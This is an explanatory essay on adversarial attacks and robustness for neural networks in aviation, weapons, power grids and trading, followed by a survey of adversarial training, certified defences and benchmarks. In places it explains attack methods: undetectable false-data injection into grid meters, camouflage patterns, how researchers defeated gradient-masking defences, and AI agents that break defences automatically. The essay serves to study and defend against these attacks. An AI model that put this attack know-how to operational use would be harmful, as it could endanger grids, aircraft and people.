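In aviation, weapons and power supply, one error can kill many people before anyone reviews it, whereas a second look at a misread medical scan can often save the patient. Neural networks have little direct control in these fields so far. Researchers have examined aviation prototypes in detail, but published work on weapons and power grids seldom involves the systems in actual use.

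### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. It doesn't use a neural network. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, includes ACAS Xu, which gives unmanned aircraft instructions to turn. Its designers worked out the best instruction for each situation in advance and stored them in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined a proposed replacement, a set of neural networks that imitate the table and need less than 3 megabytes.

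The set contains 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous instruction and the time until the two aircraft come too close in altitude. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score.

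Katz and colleagues wrote down rules that the networks should obey and had a program search for inputs that break them. If the program proves that no such input exists, the rule holds for every input in the range, which no number of tests could establish. Each of a network's 300 neurons either passes on its sum or outputs zero. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear calculation, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, too many to check one by one. The program therefore temporarily allows neurons to have outputs that match neither state, corrects them one by one, and tries both states only for neurons that it has to correct repeatedly. Trying both states for about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

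| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| With another aircraft directly ahead, never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both held in all 42 networks tested |
| With a distant, much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Held in 41 networks, no result in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Held in 1 network, failed in 35 |
| With an aircraft close by and approaching from the left, "strong right" | Held in the one network tested |
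| With a large vertical separation, never a strong turn | No result in time |
| With a large vertical separation and after "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Failed in the one network tested |

Three further rules, each for a single network, also held. The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous instruction. The last failure listed in the table was a real disagreement with the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. Such checks originally took between seconds and days but have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports on an annual contest for checking programs, in which the time limit for each of the 186 checks on these networks is under two minutes.

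Katz and colleagues also tested whether small perturbations could change the instruction in five situations. In three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in any of the inputs altered the instruction. In the other two, a change of 0.05 could alter it but one of 0.025 could not. If the inputs are scaled to a range of about 1, as is usual for these networks, 0.025 corresponds to roughly 1,500 feet of distance. These guarantees apply only to inputs close to the five situations tested. The researchers could prove robustness for all situations at once only on smaller networks.

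With only five inputs, an attacker gains little from computing a perturbation. A chosen change to five numbers has at most √5, or about 2.2, times the effect of a random one, by the earlier calculation for a single neuron. Sending a grossly false position would make more sense. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that fake radio signals could make non-existent aircraft appear on TCAS displays and possibly trigger instructions to the pilots. That attack does not require a neural network, and even a perfectly robust network would not stop it.

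### How approved instructions can still lead to a collision

Each rule in the table concerns a single instruction, but a flight depends on a long series of instructions. Bak and Tran (2022) examined the whole series in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They started from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude, and worked backwards to see whether the networks' instructions could have led there. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to keep the number of cases finite, then replayed any dangerous case without rounding.

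The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, even under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every instruction, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it when the network turned it back.

In another case, seconds before a near-collision, the network's instruction switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the other aircraft crossed the line directly behind. The network receives the other aircraft's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so a slight movement across that line changes the input from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the near-collision, which required neither an attacker nor a faulty sensor.

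Random testing would seldom have found such cases. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, an average of 17 ended in a near-collision when the aircraft started at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes. Bak and Tran could not prove that a version with rounded inputs was safe at all speeds. They proved it was safe when the aircraft using the system flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, faster than airliners normally cruise, and when it flew at a fixed 200 feet per second and the other aircraft at a fixed 185.

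*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) proposes running a network on every entry in the original table and storing the entries it gets wrong. In flight, the computer checks the stored entries first and uses the network only if it finds no match. On simplified, open-source versions of the system, the best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries. The network and stored entries together were almost 1,000 times smaller than the table for turns and more than ten times smaller than the table for climbs and descents.

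This method reproduces the table exactly, but only at the points in the table. An earlier version also covered the values between them, though its developers tested it only at fixed speeds and with both aircraft at the same altitude. Neither version can detect a false position from a sensor. If such a network entered service, the remaining protection would come from air traffic control, the other aircraft's own warning system and, if there is one, a pilot looking out of the window.

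### Landing by camera

A proof about ACAS Xu can start from a simple statement, such as "if an aircraft is close and approaching from the left, turn right", because the network receives the distance and direction as numbers. A camera-based landing system receives pixels, and *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) identifies the central difficulty as the lack of a mathematical model that links the aircraft's position to the image. Without one, nobody can specify which of the possible images show a runway, or state the rule that the network should obey for all of them.

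Researchers can produce only narrower proofs. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for networks that draw a box around the runway. The method calculates how much the box is guaranteed to overlap the correct one when the image changes within set limits.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, studied camera movements rather than changes to single pixels. They tested a network that reports whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue the approach. For each test image, they tried to prove that the network's answer stayed the same for every camera movement up to a limit. They succeeded for 16% of the images with shifts of up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% with rotations of up to one degree.

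The method works with upper and lower bounds for each pixel, so a failed proof doesn't mean the network would give a wrong answer. The developers also hadn't trained this network to be robust. But the limits are tiny compared with a real approach. An airliner landing at 70 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in about 1.4 milliseconds.

Airliners that land automatically normally follow radio beams from the airport. Landing by camera is still mostly a proposal, although Airbus demonstrated it with a test aircraft in 2020. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists it among concrete uses of AI in aviation. Someone near an airport could try to mislead such a system with lights or painted surfaces, but low sun, snow and wet tarmac would affect far more landings. The best protection is an independent measurement of position, such as the radio beam, and enough height to abandon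 the landing.

People misread runways too. In July 2017 the crew of an Air Canada jet in San Francisco mistook a taxiway with four waiting airliners for the runway. According to US accident investigators, the jet came within about 60 feet of the ground before climbing away. A network could improve on this without being perfect, but it would provide no independent check if it confused the same two rows of lights as the crew.

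### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

By September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had not adopted binding rules specifically for machine learning. Ordinary aviation rules still apply, and EASA (2026) says that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications, which it describes as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

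Guidance has advanced further than the rules. A 2024 guidance paper covers systems that assist people or act under their supervision. A proposed new edition adds operations in which the person responsible may be far away or absent. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August.

Under this approach, a manufacturer has to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the training data represent them, test the network's robustness, and monitor it in service. The evidence should cover abnormal and borderline conditions as well as normal ones. Christensen and colleagues add that, under the guidance, statistical tests alone are not enough, because no finite set of tests can cover every input.

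They also report that conventional approval methods have worked for a few networks up to level C on aviation's scale of criticality. Level A, the highest, is for functions whose failure could cause a crash. Networks at that level therefore have no established route to approval yet. This is a stronger barrier than a robustness target, because it keeps networks out of the most critical functions until someone finds a convincing way to prove them safe.

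EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has training, a useful alert and a realistic way to take over. For software tools used on the ground, the agency accepts lighter requirements if someone independently verifies all of the output.

### Patterns that hide vehicles from the air

Armed forces already use neural networks to search pictures from drones and satellites. The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017 to detect objects in drone video. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed that such software had helped find targets for air strikes and that people made the decisions. The enemy can alter the input most easily, because it owns the vehicles and can paint them, cover them or build decoys.

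In 2020 Adhikari and colleagues computed patterns to hide large military assets, such as parked planes, from a detector that examines aerial pictures. A pattern that covered only a small part of a plane could keep the detector from finding it. Du and colleagues later printed patterns and put them on or beside real cars, which made a detector much less reliable on aerial pictures. Neither group tested a military system. There is little public evidence about how such systems perform under attack, and armed forces have good reason not to release more.

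The effect a pattern can have depends on how many pixels it covers in the image. Suppose a pattern covers 1.5 by 2 metres of a car's roof. A drone whose pixels each cover 2 centimetres records it as 7,500 pixels, or 22,500 colour values. A good commercial satellite, with pixels of about 30 centimetres, records it as only about 33 pixels, or 100 values. By the single-neuron calculation, chosen changes have at most 150 times the effect of random ones in the drone's image, and at most 10 times in the satellite's. Networks that analyse satellite images should therefore be easier to mislead with large objects than with fine patterns.

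Russia has put car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Moore said in 2024 that this makes it hard for many image-recognition models to identify a plane. She gave no error rates, and the tyres may have had other purposes. But if she is right, a crude physical change has already caused the kind of failure that researchers compute patterns to produce, as the sceptics would expect.

An unfamiliar viewing angle can also make a network fail to recognise an object. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to recognise a missile from one angle and then had to find missiles from another. It was right perhaps 25% of the time, although it indicated 90% confidence.

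### Missing a target and attacking the wrong one

A recogniser that misses a missile launcher leaves it free to fire, and one that mistakes a bus for a launcher may cause an attack on civilians. Most research on patterns meant to fool aerial recognisers concerns missed targets, the error a vehicle's owner wants, but patterns can also cause false identifications. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues made a plastic turtle with a computed pattern, and a general image classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different angles. They knew the classifier's internal values, and nobody has publicly shown the same effect on a targeting system.

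Making a recogniser more sensitive reduces missed targets but causes more false alarms. Suppose an area contains 10 launchers and 10,000 civilian vehicles. A recogniser that finds 90% of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for launchers would report 9 launchers and 100 civilian vehicles. More than nine in ten reports would be wrong, even without an attack. Reviewing all 109 reports at two minutes each would take one person over three and a half hours. A person with only seconds to decide can do little more than trust the machine or refuse to act.

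The loss of a British Tornado jet on 23 March 2003 shows how weak human review can be. A US Patriot air-defence battery, which did not use a neural network, classified the returning aircraft as an incoming missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both airmen died. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery's crew had no direct link to wider air-traffic information. They were not an independent check on the system's decision because they relied largely on its own information.

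The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires such weapons to work as expected against adversaries who adapt. It sets no minimum time for the human decision, and it exempts some supervised defences against fast attacks from the special approval other autonomous weapons need. This is understandable when a missile is about to hit a ship, but it leaves the least human review where an error would take effect fastest. Three safeguards would help even if nobody has time to review the decision: a second sensor of a different kind, a map of protected sites that the software can't override, and strict limits on where and when a weapon may fire.

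### Altered readings in power grids and plants

Electricity companies use neural networks to forecast demand, and operators use the forecasts to decide which power stations should run. In 2019 Chen, Tan and Zhang showed in simulations that an attacker who did not know the forecasting model could raise or lower the demand forecasts by altering only the temperatures in an online weather forecast.

Suppose a grid needs 40,000 megawatts and an attack lowers the demand forecast by 3%, leaving the grid 1,200 megawatts short. A reserve of 1,500 megawatts would cover this unless a large power station failed at the same time. Operators would also see demand exceed the forecast and could start more generators, so the most likely result is higher costs.

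Control rooms must also estimate the current state of the grid from many meter readings, some of them faulty. The usual method relies on equations rather than a neural network. It searches for the state x that best explains the readings z, using a matrix H that describes the grid, and raises an alarm if the remaining error z − Hx is too large. In 2009 Liu, Ning and Reiter pointed out that an attacker can add Hc to the readings, where c is any false change to the state. The estimate then moves from x to x + c, and the remaining error stays the same:

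(z + Hc) − H(x + c) = z − Hx

In the simplest case, two meters measure the same power line. If an attacker changes one reading from 100 to 120 megawatts, the readings no longer match and an alarm goes off, but if he changes both to the same wrong value, no alarm goes off. He therefore needs to know the grid and have access to the right combination of meters.

Researchers have proposed neural networks to detect such tampering, but these can be misled too. Erba and colleagues (2020) tested detectors on data from WADI, a small water-distribution plant built for research. By altering the readings from 4 of the 82 sensors, an attacker could reduce the share of malicious activity a detector detected from 68% to 12%. The attacker needed access to the plant's sensor data.

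Conventional protection would still act in all these cases. Relays disconnect a line when they measure a dangerous current on it, whatever the control room's software reports. If demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls and automatic switches cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied. This happened in Britain on 9 August 2019, when the grid suddenly lost several generators. About a million customers lost power, most for less than an hour.

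Such protection has limits. Before the blackout of 14 August 2003 in the US and Canada, one control centre's estimate of the grid's state was unusable because data was missing, and a power company's alarm system had failed. Relays then disconnected overloaded lines, which protected the lines but spread the outage to about 50 million people. Researchers later linked around 90 additional deaths in New York City to the blackout. No attacker was involved, but the case shows that incorrect information about the grid can contribute to a catastrophe if control room operators don't notice the error in time.

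Someone who already has access to the controls has little need to alter a neural network's inputs. In December 2015, intruders in Ukraine used power companies' remote controls to cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. In 2017, attackers reached the devices meant to shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in an emergency. The plant shut down safely, but the attack shows that a conventional safeguard is an independent check only if an intruder can't reach it through the same computer network as the system it protects.

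### Trading on altered market data

Many firms trade automatically, but they rarely disclose how much neural networks influence their orders. Any trader can alter the data these programs receive by placing orders. Goldblum and colleagues (2021) simulated an attacker who places orders to mislead a network's price forecast. No trader is publicly known to have done this with a computed perturbation. An older and simpler deception, placing orders with the intent to cancel them, is illegal in the US.

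False information can move linked markets within minutes. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. US shares briefly lost about $136 billion in value and recovered once people learned the report was false. If many firms traded using similar neural networks, one misleading pattern could make them all sell at once.

Unlike an aircraft in flight, an exchange can stop operating. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a five-second pause in one important market was enough for prices to begin recovering. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from pre-crash prices, but investors who had sold at a 50% loss did not get their money back.

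## Whether networks can be made robust, and at what price

Most of the safeguards described so far, such as a second sensor, a fixed limit on a dose or a pause in trading, are outside the network. They would matter less if developers could train networks that small perturbations don't mislead. Researchers have worked on this for more than a decade, and their most successful method is adversarial training.

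### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training adds an opponent to the ordinary process of adjusting a network's weights, θ. For each training example, the software first computes the perturbation δ that makes the loss as large as possible within the budget ε, and then adjusts the weights to reduce that larger loss:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

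E is the average over the training examples, x is an input and y is its correct class. The opponent maximises the same quantity that training minimises. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a deep network, so developers approximate it with several small gradient steps. They also have to recompute the perturbations throughout training, because a perturbation that caused an error earlier may no longer work after the weights change.

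Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computing as an ordinary one. Robust networks also need far more examples. The best network in that study learned from 300 million artificial images, while an ordinary CIFAR-10 network might go through the 50,000 real training images 200 times, for a total of 10 million. Training on 30 times as many images, with nine times the computing for each, takes 270 times the computing overall, even if the network is no larger. This is within Raff and colleagues' estimate of 100 to more than 1,000 times.

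### What the best networks achieve

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The older figures below come from RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. The rest come from the project's later tables, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

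| Test | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0% |
| | Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | Best in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| | Best (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, budget 4/255 | Ordinary | 76.52% | 0% |
| | Best | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The best ImageNet network has a higher accuracy on unaltered images than the ordinary one only because it uses a newer and larger design.

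An attacker who knows everything about the most robust CIFAR-10 network can still make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. On ImageNet, the fraction is about a quarter when the allowed change is half as large. Both are far below the 100% possible against undefended networks, but an attacker can still search for an image that works.

Progress has also slowed. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose by 22 points between 2018 and late 2020, but by only 8 points after that. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) noted in July 2026 that the newest network in the ranking dated from 2024. Researchers may have stopped making progress on this test or lost interest in it.

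Small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. Bunzel lists the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but RobustBench's table puts the same network second, at 73.10%. RobustBench aims to report the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, so somebody probably found a stronger attack than AutoAttack. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures for a MeanSparse network are 62.12% and 58.92%.

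To measure how much accuracy networks lose when they are made robust, Bunzel compared all 186 networks in the ranking with ordinary ones. On average, the robust networks were 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and 18 points less on ImageNet. Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, because it excludes differences unrelated to adversarial training. The gap was then about 8 points on both tests, and 14 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs. These averages include many old networks. The ten most robust on CIFAR-10 trailed the best ordinary network by about 6 points. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and collections of models without retraining the networks, so differences in training may account for a point or two either way.

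Leaving aside the cost of training, the earlier cost formula implies that the best CIFAR-10 network would be worth using if 1% of inputs were attacks and each successful attack did at least eight times as much harm as an ordinary error. But CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and no business depends on classifying them.

These scores also cover only one kind of perturbation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note that training against changes of up to ε per value gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier researchers reduced networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10% by shifting the colours of pictures without changing their brightness.

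### How far more computing could go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether robust networks were simply too small or had too few examples. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million artificial images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

L = a / N^α + b / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains however much computing the developer uses. Bartoldson and colleagues converted the loss into accuracy and found that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality.

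The formula led to better combinations of network size and data. Networks built this way matched the previous record with 20% less computing, then beat it by about three points with more. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. The record network used a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extends the curve almost a billion times beyond the data. Even if the estimate is wrong by a large factor, reaching human performance through more computing alone would still be impractical.

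They also showed people some of the images that had misled their best network. They estimate that the perturbation had changed about 10% of all attacked images so much that the original label no longer fitted. One image labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. To get a perfect score, a network would therefore have to give answers that people would consider wrong. The human study was small, but its result matches the 90% limit that the researchers had obtained independently from the formula. If both are right, the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 is about 16 points rather than 26.

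In earlier experiments cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, perturbations computed on robust networks were more likely to mislead people too. As a network becomes more robust, the attacks that still work within the perturbation budget have to alter what the picture shows.

Later research only partly supports the claim that scale improves robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that larger networks generally resist attacks better on ImageNet, but that larger language models are not consistently more robust than smaller ones. Developers of assistants and agents, which combine an image encoder with a language model, therefore can't assume that a larger version will be harder to mislead.

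### Why so many defences failed

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so researchers have proposed many defences that need less. Most of those that others examined closely did not work. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences that had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of the nine only made the gradient useless to the attacker, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partially.

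A simple filter can block a standard attack without making the network more robust. Suppose software rounds every colour value to one of a few levels before the network processes the picture. Changing a value slightly usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But the pictures that would mislead the network are as close to the original as before. Athalye and colleagues got around such filters by computing the gradient as if the filter were absent, which is a good approximation because the filter hardly changes the picture. For defences that processed the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defences passed the input through so many stages of calculation that the gradient became uselessly large or small, and for these they rewrote the problem to avoid those stages.

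Six of the seven defences, when used alone, left the network with an accuracy of 9% or less under attack. The two defences that did not hide the gradient were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept an accuracy of 47%, consistent with their claim.

The original developers could have noticed the problem. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, and an attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't. If either does worse, the attack is probably failing for technical reasons. Another sign is that the network still gives correct answers when the attacker may change the picture without limit, since the attacker could then replace it with a different one.

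Athalye and colleagues also explain why weak defences get published so easily. A single successful attack breaks a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack works. Any measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit, which the next attack may lower. *RobustBench* (2020) responded by excluding defences that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run a search each time they classify an input, unless they have a mathematical guarantee. Gmail's defence would fail a white-box test, because it depends on a secret key.

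Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis had shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective. They tested whether AI agents could break defences without human help. Each agent received a description of a defence and its code, and had to produce images that defeated it. The agent that did best on 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises broke 75% of them, but only 13% of the 51 defences taken from real research code. Another agent broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences from research code.

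The exercises were rewritten versions of real defences, so the difference probably comes largely from untidy code. The researchers struggled with the code too. They selected 211 papers with published code but could get the defences in only 46 to run. An attacker may therefore fail against a weak defence because its code is hard to use. The agents used models that are now old, so 21% probably underestimates what current ones can do.

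### A guarantee based on noise

Randomised smoothing provides a proof of robustness rather than a test result. The software makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and has the network classify them all. The answer is the class that most copies receive. Sun and colleagues used the same idea to strengthen perceptual hashes.

The proof doesn't depend on how the network works. A perturbation shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is short compared with the noise, the shifted copies cover nearly the same range of pictures as the originals did, so the share of votes for each class can change only slightly. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out exactly how far an attacker can go before the majority might change:

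R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and p_B is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. No perturbation shorter than R can change the result. A perturbation's length is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 1.

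Suppose σ is 0.5, which is very heavy noise, and the network still gives 99% of the copies the same class. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 1.16. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture, alters each value by only 0.003, less than one brightness step out of 255. The guarantee doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white, because that change has a length of √3, or 1.73.

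An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 12.2, about ten times the guaranteed radius. To extend the guarantee to this perturbation at the same probabilities, the noise would need a standard deviation more than five times the range from black to white, which would make any picture unrecognizable. The guarantee is more useful for small inputs. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the same radius allows a change of about five brightness steps in every value, although such a small picture would be much harder to classify through such heavy noise.

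Smoothing is also slow to use, because the software has to estimate p_A from a sample of copies. Even if the network gives every copy the same class, it takes about 300 copies to be 95% confident that p_A is at least 0.99. A company could run that many for an occasional loan application, but a car's computer would have trouble doing so for every camera image.

The proofs about ACAS Xu avoided both problems because those networks are small and have only five inputs. For large networks that process images, developers currently have to choose between a proof that covers only very small changes and a test result that a better attack may overturn.

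### Why the weakness persists

Researchers still disagree about why these errors are so hard to remove. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) argues that a network assigns far too many inputs to each category. People would call only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures a cat, but a network also confidently labels as "cat" an enormous number that look like random noise to people. The pictures it labels "cat" lie so close together that any other picture has one nearby.

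To measure this, Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and changed it step by step until the network was at least 90% confident that it belonged to a chosen class. They did this many times and calculated in how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance in one direction. If the pictures vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d equals k. Pictures that differ only in overall brightness would have a dimension of 1, and pictures of pure noise the size of CIFAR-10's would have a dimension of 3,072.

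Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class had a dimension of about 10 by this measure, and about 20 by another. The set of pictures an ordinary network assigned to a class had a dimension of about 3,060. For ImageNet, the figures were about 20 for real photographs and more than 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, for a standard network. CLIP, the public network used in many of the attacks on AI assistants, produced similar results, and the set of pictures it matched to a string of meaningless letters was as large as the set it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

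If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have smaller sets. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks from RobustBench. In the most robust ones, the sets' dimension was about 250, still more than ten times that of real photographs. A few classes had dimensions between 80 and 140, and for these the procedure sometimes turned noise into a recognisable horse, dog or deer. In a network with 43% accuracy under attack, the dimensions were in the thousands and every sample looked like noise.

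The measurements fit the explanation well but don't establish causation. The sampling method may produce part of the pattern by itself. Each sample began as random noise, which already has close to the maximum dimension, and the procedure ended once the network was confident enough. A non-robust network can reach that confidence after a tiny change, so the finished sample is still almost pure noise and its dimension has to be high. Dimension and robustness would then both measure the network's sensitivity to small changes.

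Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a simplified model in which each category is an ellipsoid. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072. But changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a squared length of only about 3, so the model explains why categories are closer together than expected, but not why such small changes succeed. In real networks, the measured distances fell much further, towards zero.

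The argument improves on some rival explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed networks' near-linear behaviour, which by itself doesn't explain why attacks with many small steps work better than attacks with a single large one. Sutton and colleagues, among others, traced the weakness to the number of input values, but that number is the same for all CIFAR-10 networks, and their accuracy under attack ranges from 0% to 74%. Mouton and colleagues used tissue images to test the explanation that networks rely on patterns people can't interpret. This explanation is compatible with the new argument, since such a network would accept many pictures that contain only those patterns.

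### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Engineers who protect a running service usually aim only to make an attack cost more than it brings in, which doesn't require a network that sees the way people do. Gmail's defence follows this approach, as do rate limits, frequent retraining and most of the other measures that the sceptics recommend.

The approach works well against people who attack for money, as long as each attacker has to repeat the work. Suppose it takes an expert two weeks and $10,000 to defeat a shopping agent's defence, and a dishonest seller gains $50 from each wrong purchase. He needs 200 wrong purchases to break even, and the platform may well catch him first. But if he sells the method to 1,000 other sellers, the cost per seller falls to $10. AI agents could also lower the cost without anyone sharing a method, which is why Carlini and colleagues' results matter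 here. Cost may not deter someone who wants to bring down an aircraft.

Salvatore and colleagues didn't try a training method that shrinks a network's categories, which would test their explanation directly. Researchers could train two networks with the same design, data and amount of computing, penalizing oversized categories in only one. If that network withstood attacks designed specifically against it much better than the other did, the explanation would have practical value, and developers might get past the limits of adversarial training. If its categories shrank but attacks still succeeded, their size would be only a symptom of the vulnerability.

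The practical view could be right even if networks remain far less robust than people, so it needs a different test. A company could pay independent teams to defeat its system by any means and record the hours and money each method takes, including the use of AI agents. Perturbations would be a tolerable weakness if they consistently cost more than the easiest alternative and more than the attack is worth. Few published studies have measured this, and the tests would have to be repeated whenever the tools improve.

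### Whether resisting attacks also helps in fog

A network trained to resist attacks may do worse on images with fog. In an example from RobustBench's documentation, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 74.4% of pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three networks with adversarial training correctly classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. In 2019, Yin and colleagues suggested that this happens because adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad areas of light and dark, which fog alters.

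Adversarial training improves average accuracy across many kinds of disturbance, including noise and blur. In the same tables, an ordinary network is right on 73.5% of disturbed CIFAR-10 pictures, and one of the better attack-resistant networks on 82.8%. But networks designed for such disturbances do better. The best is right on 92.8% of disturbed pictures and 96.6% of clear ones, so its robustness to disturbances does not lower its accuracy on clear pictures.

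A railway concerned mainly about weather should therefore train its crossing cameras on pictures of fog, snow and glare, which takes less computation than adversarial training and works better. If it also expects attackers, it should test for weather and attacks separately, because a network could have a good average score across all disturbances and still fail in fog. Neither kind of training can help a network detect a car that fog hides completely.
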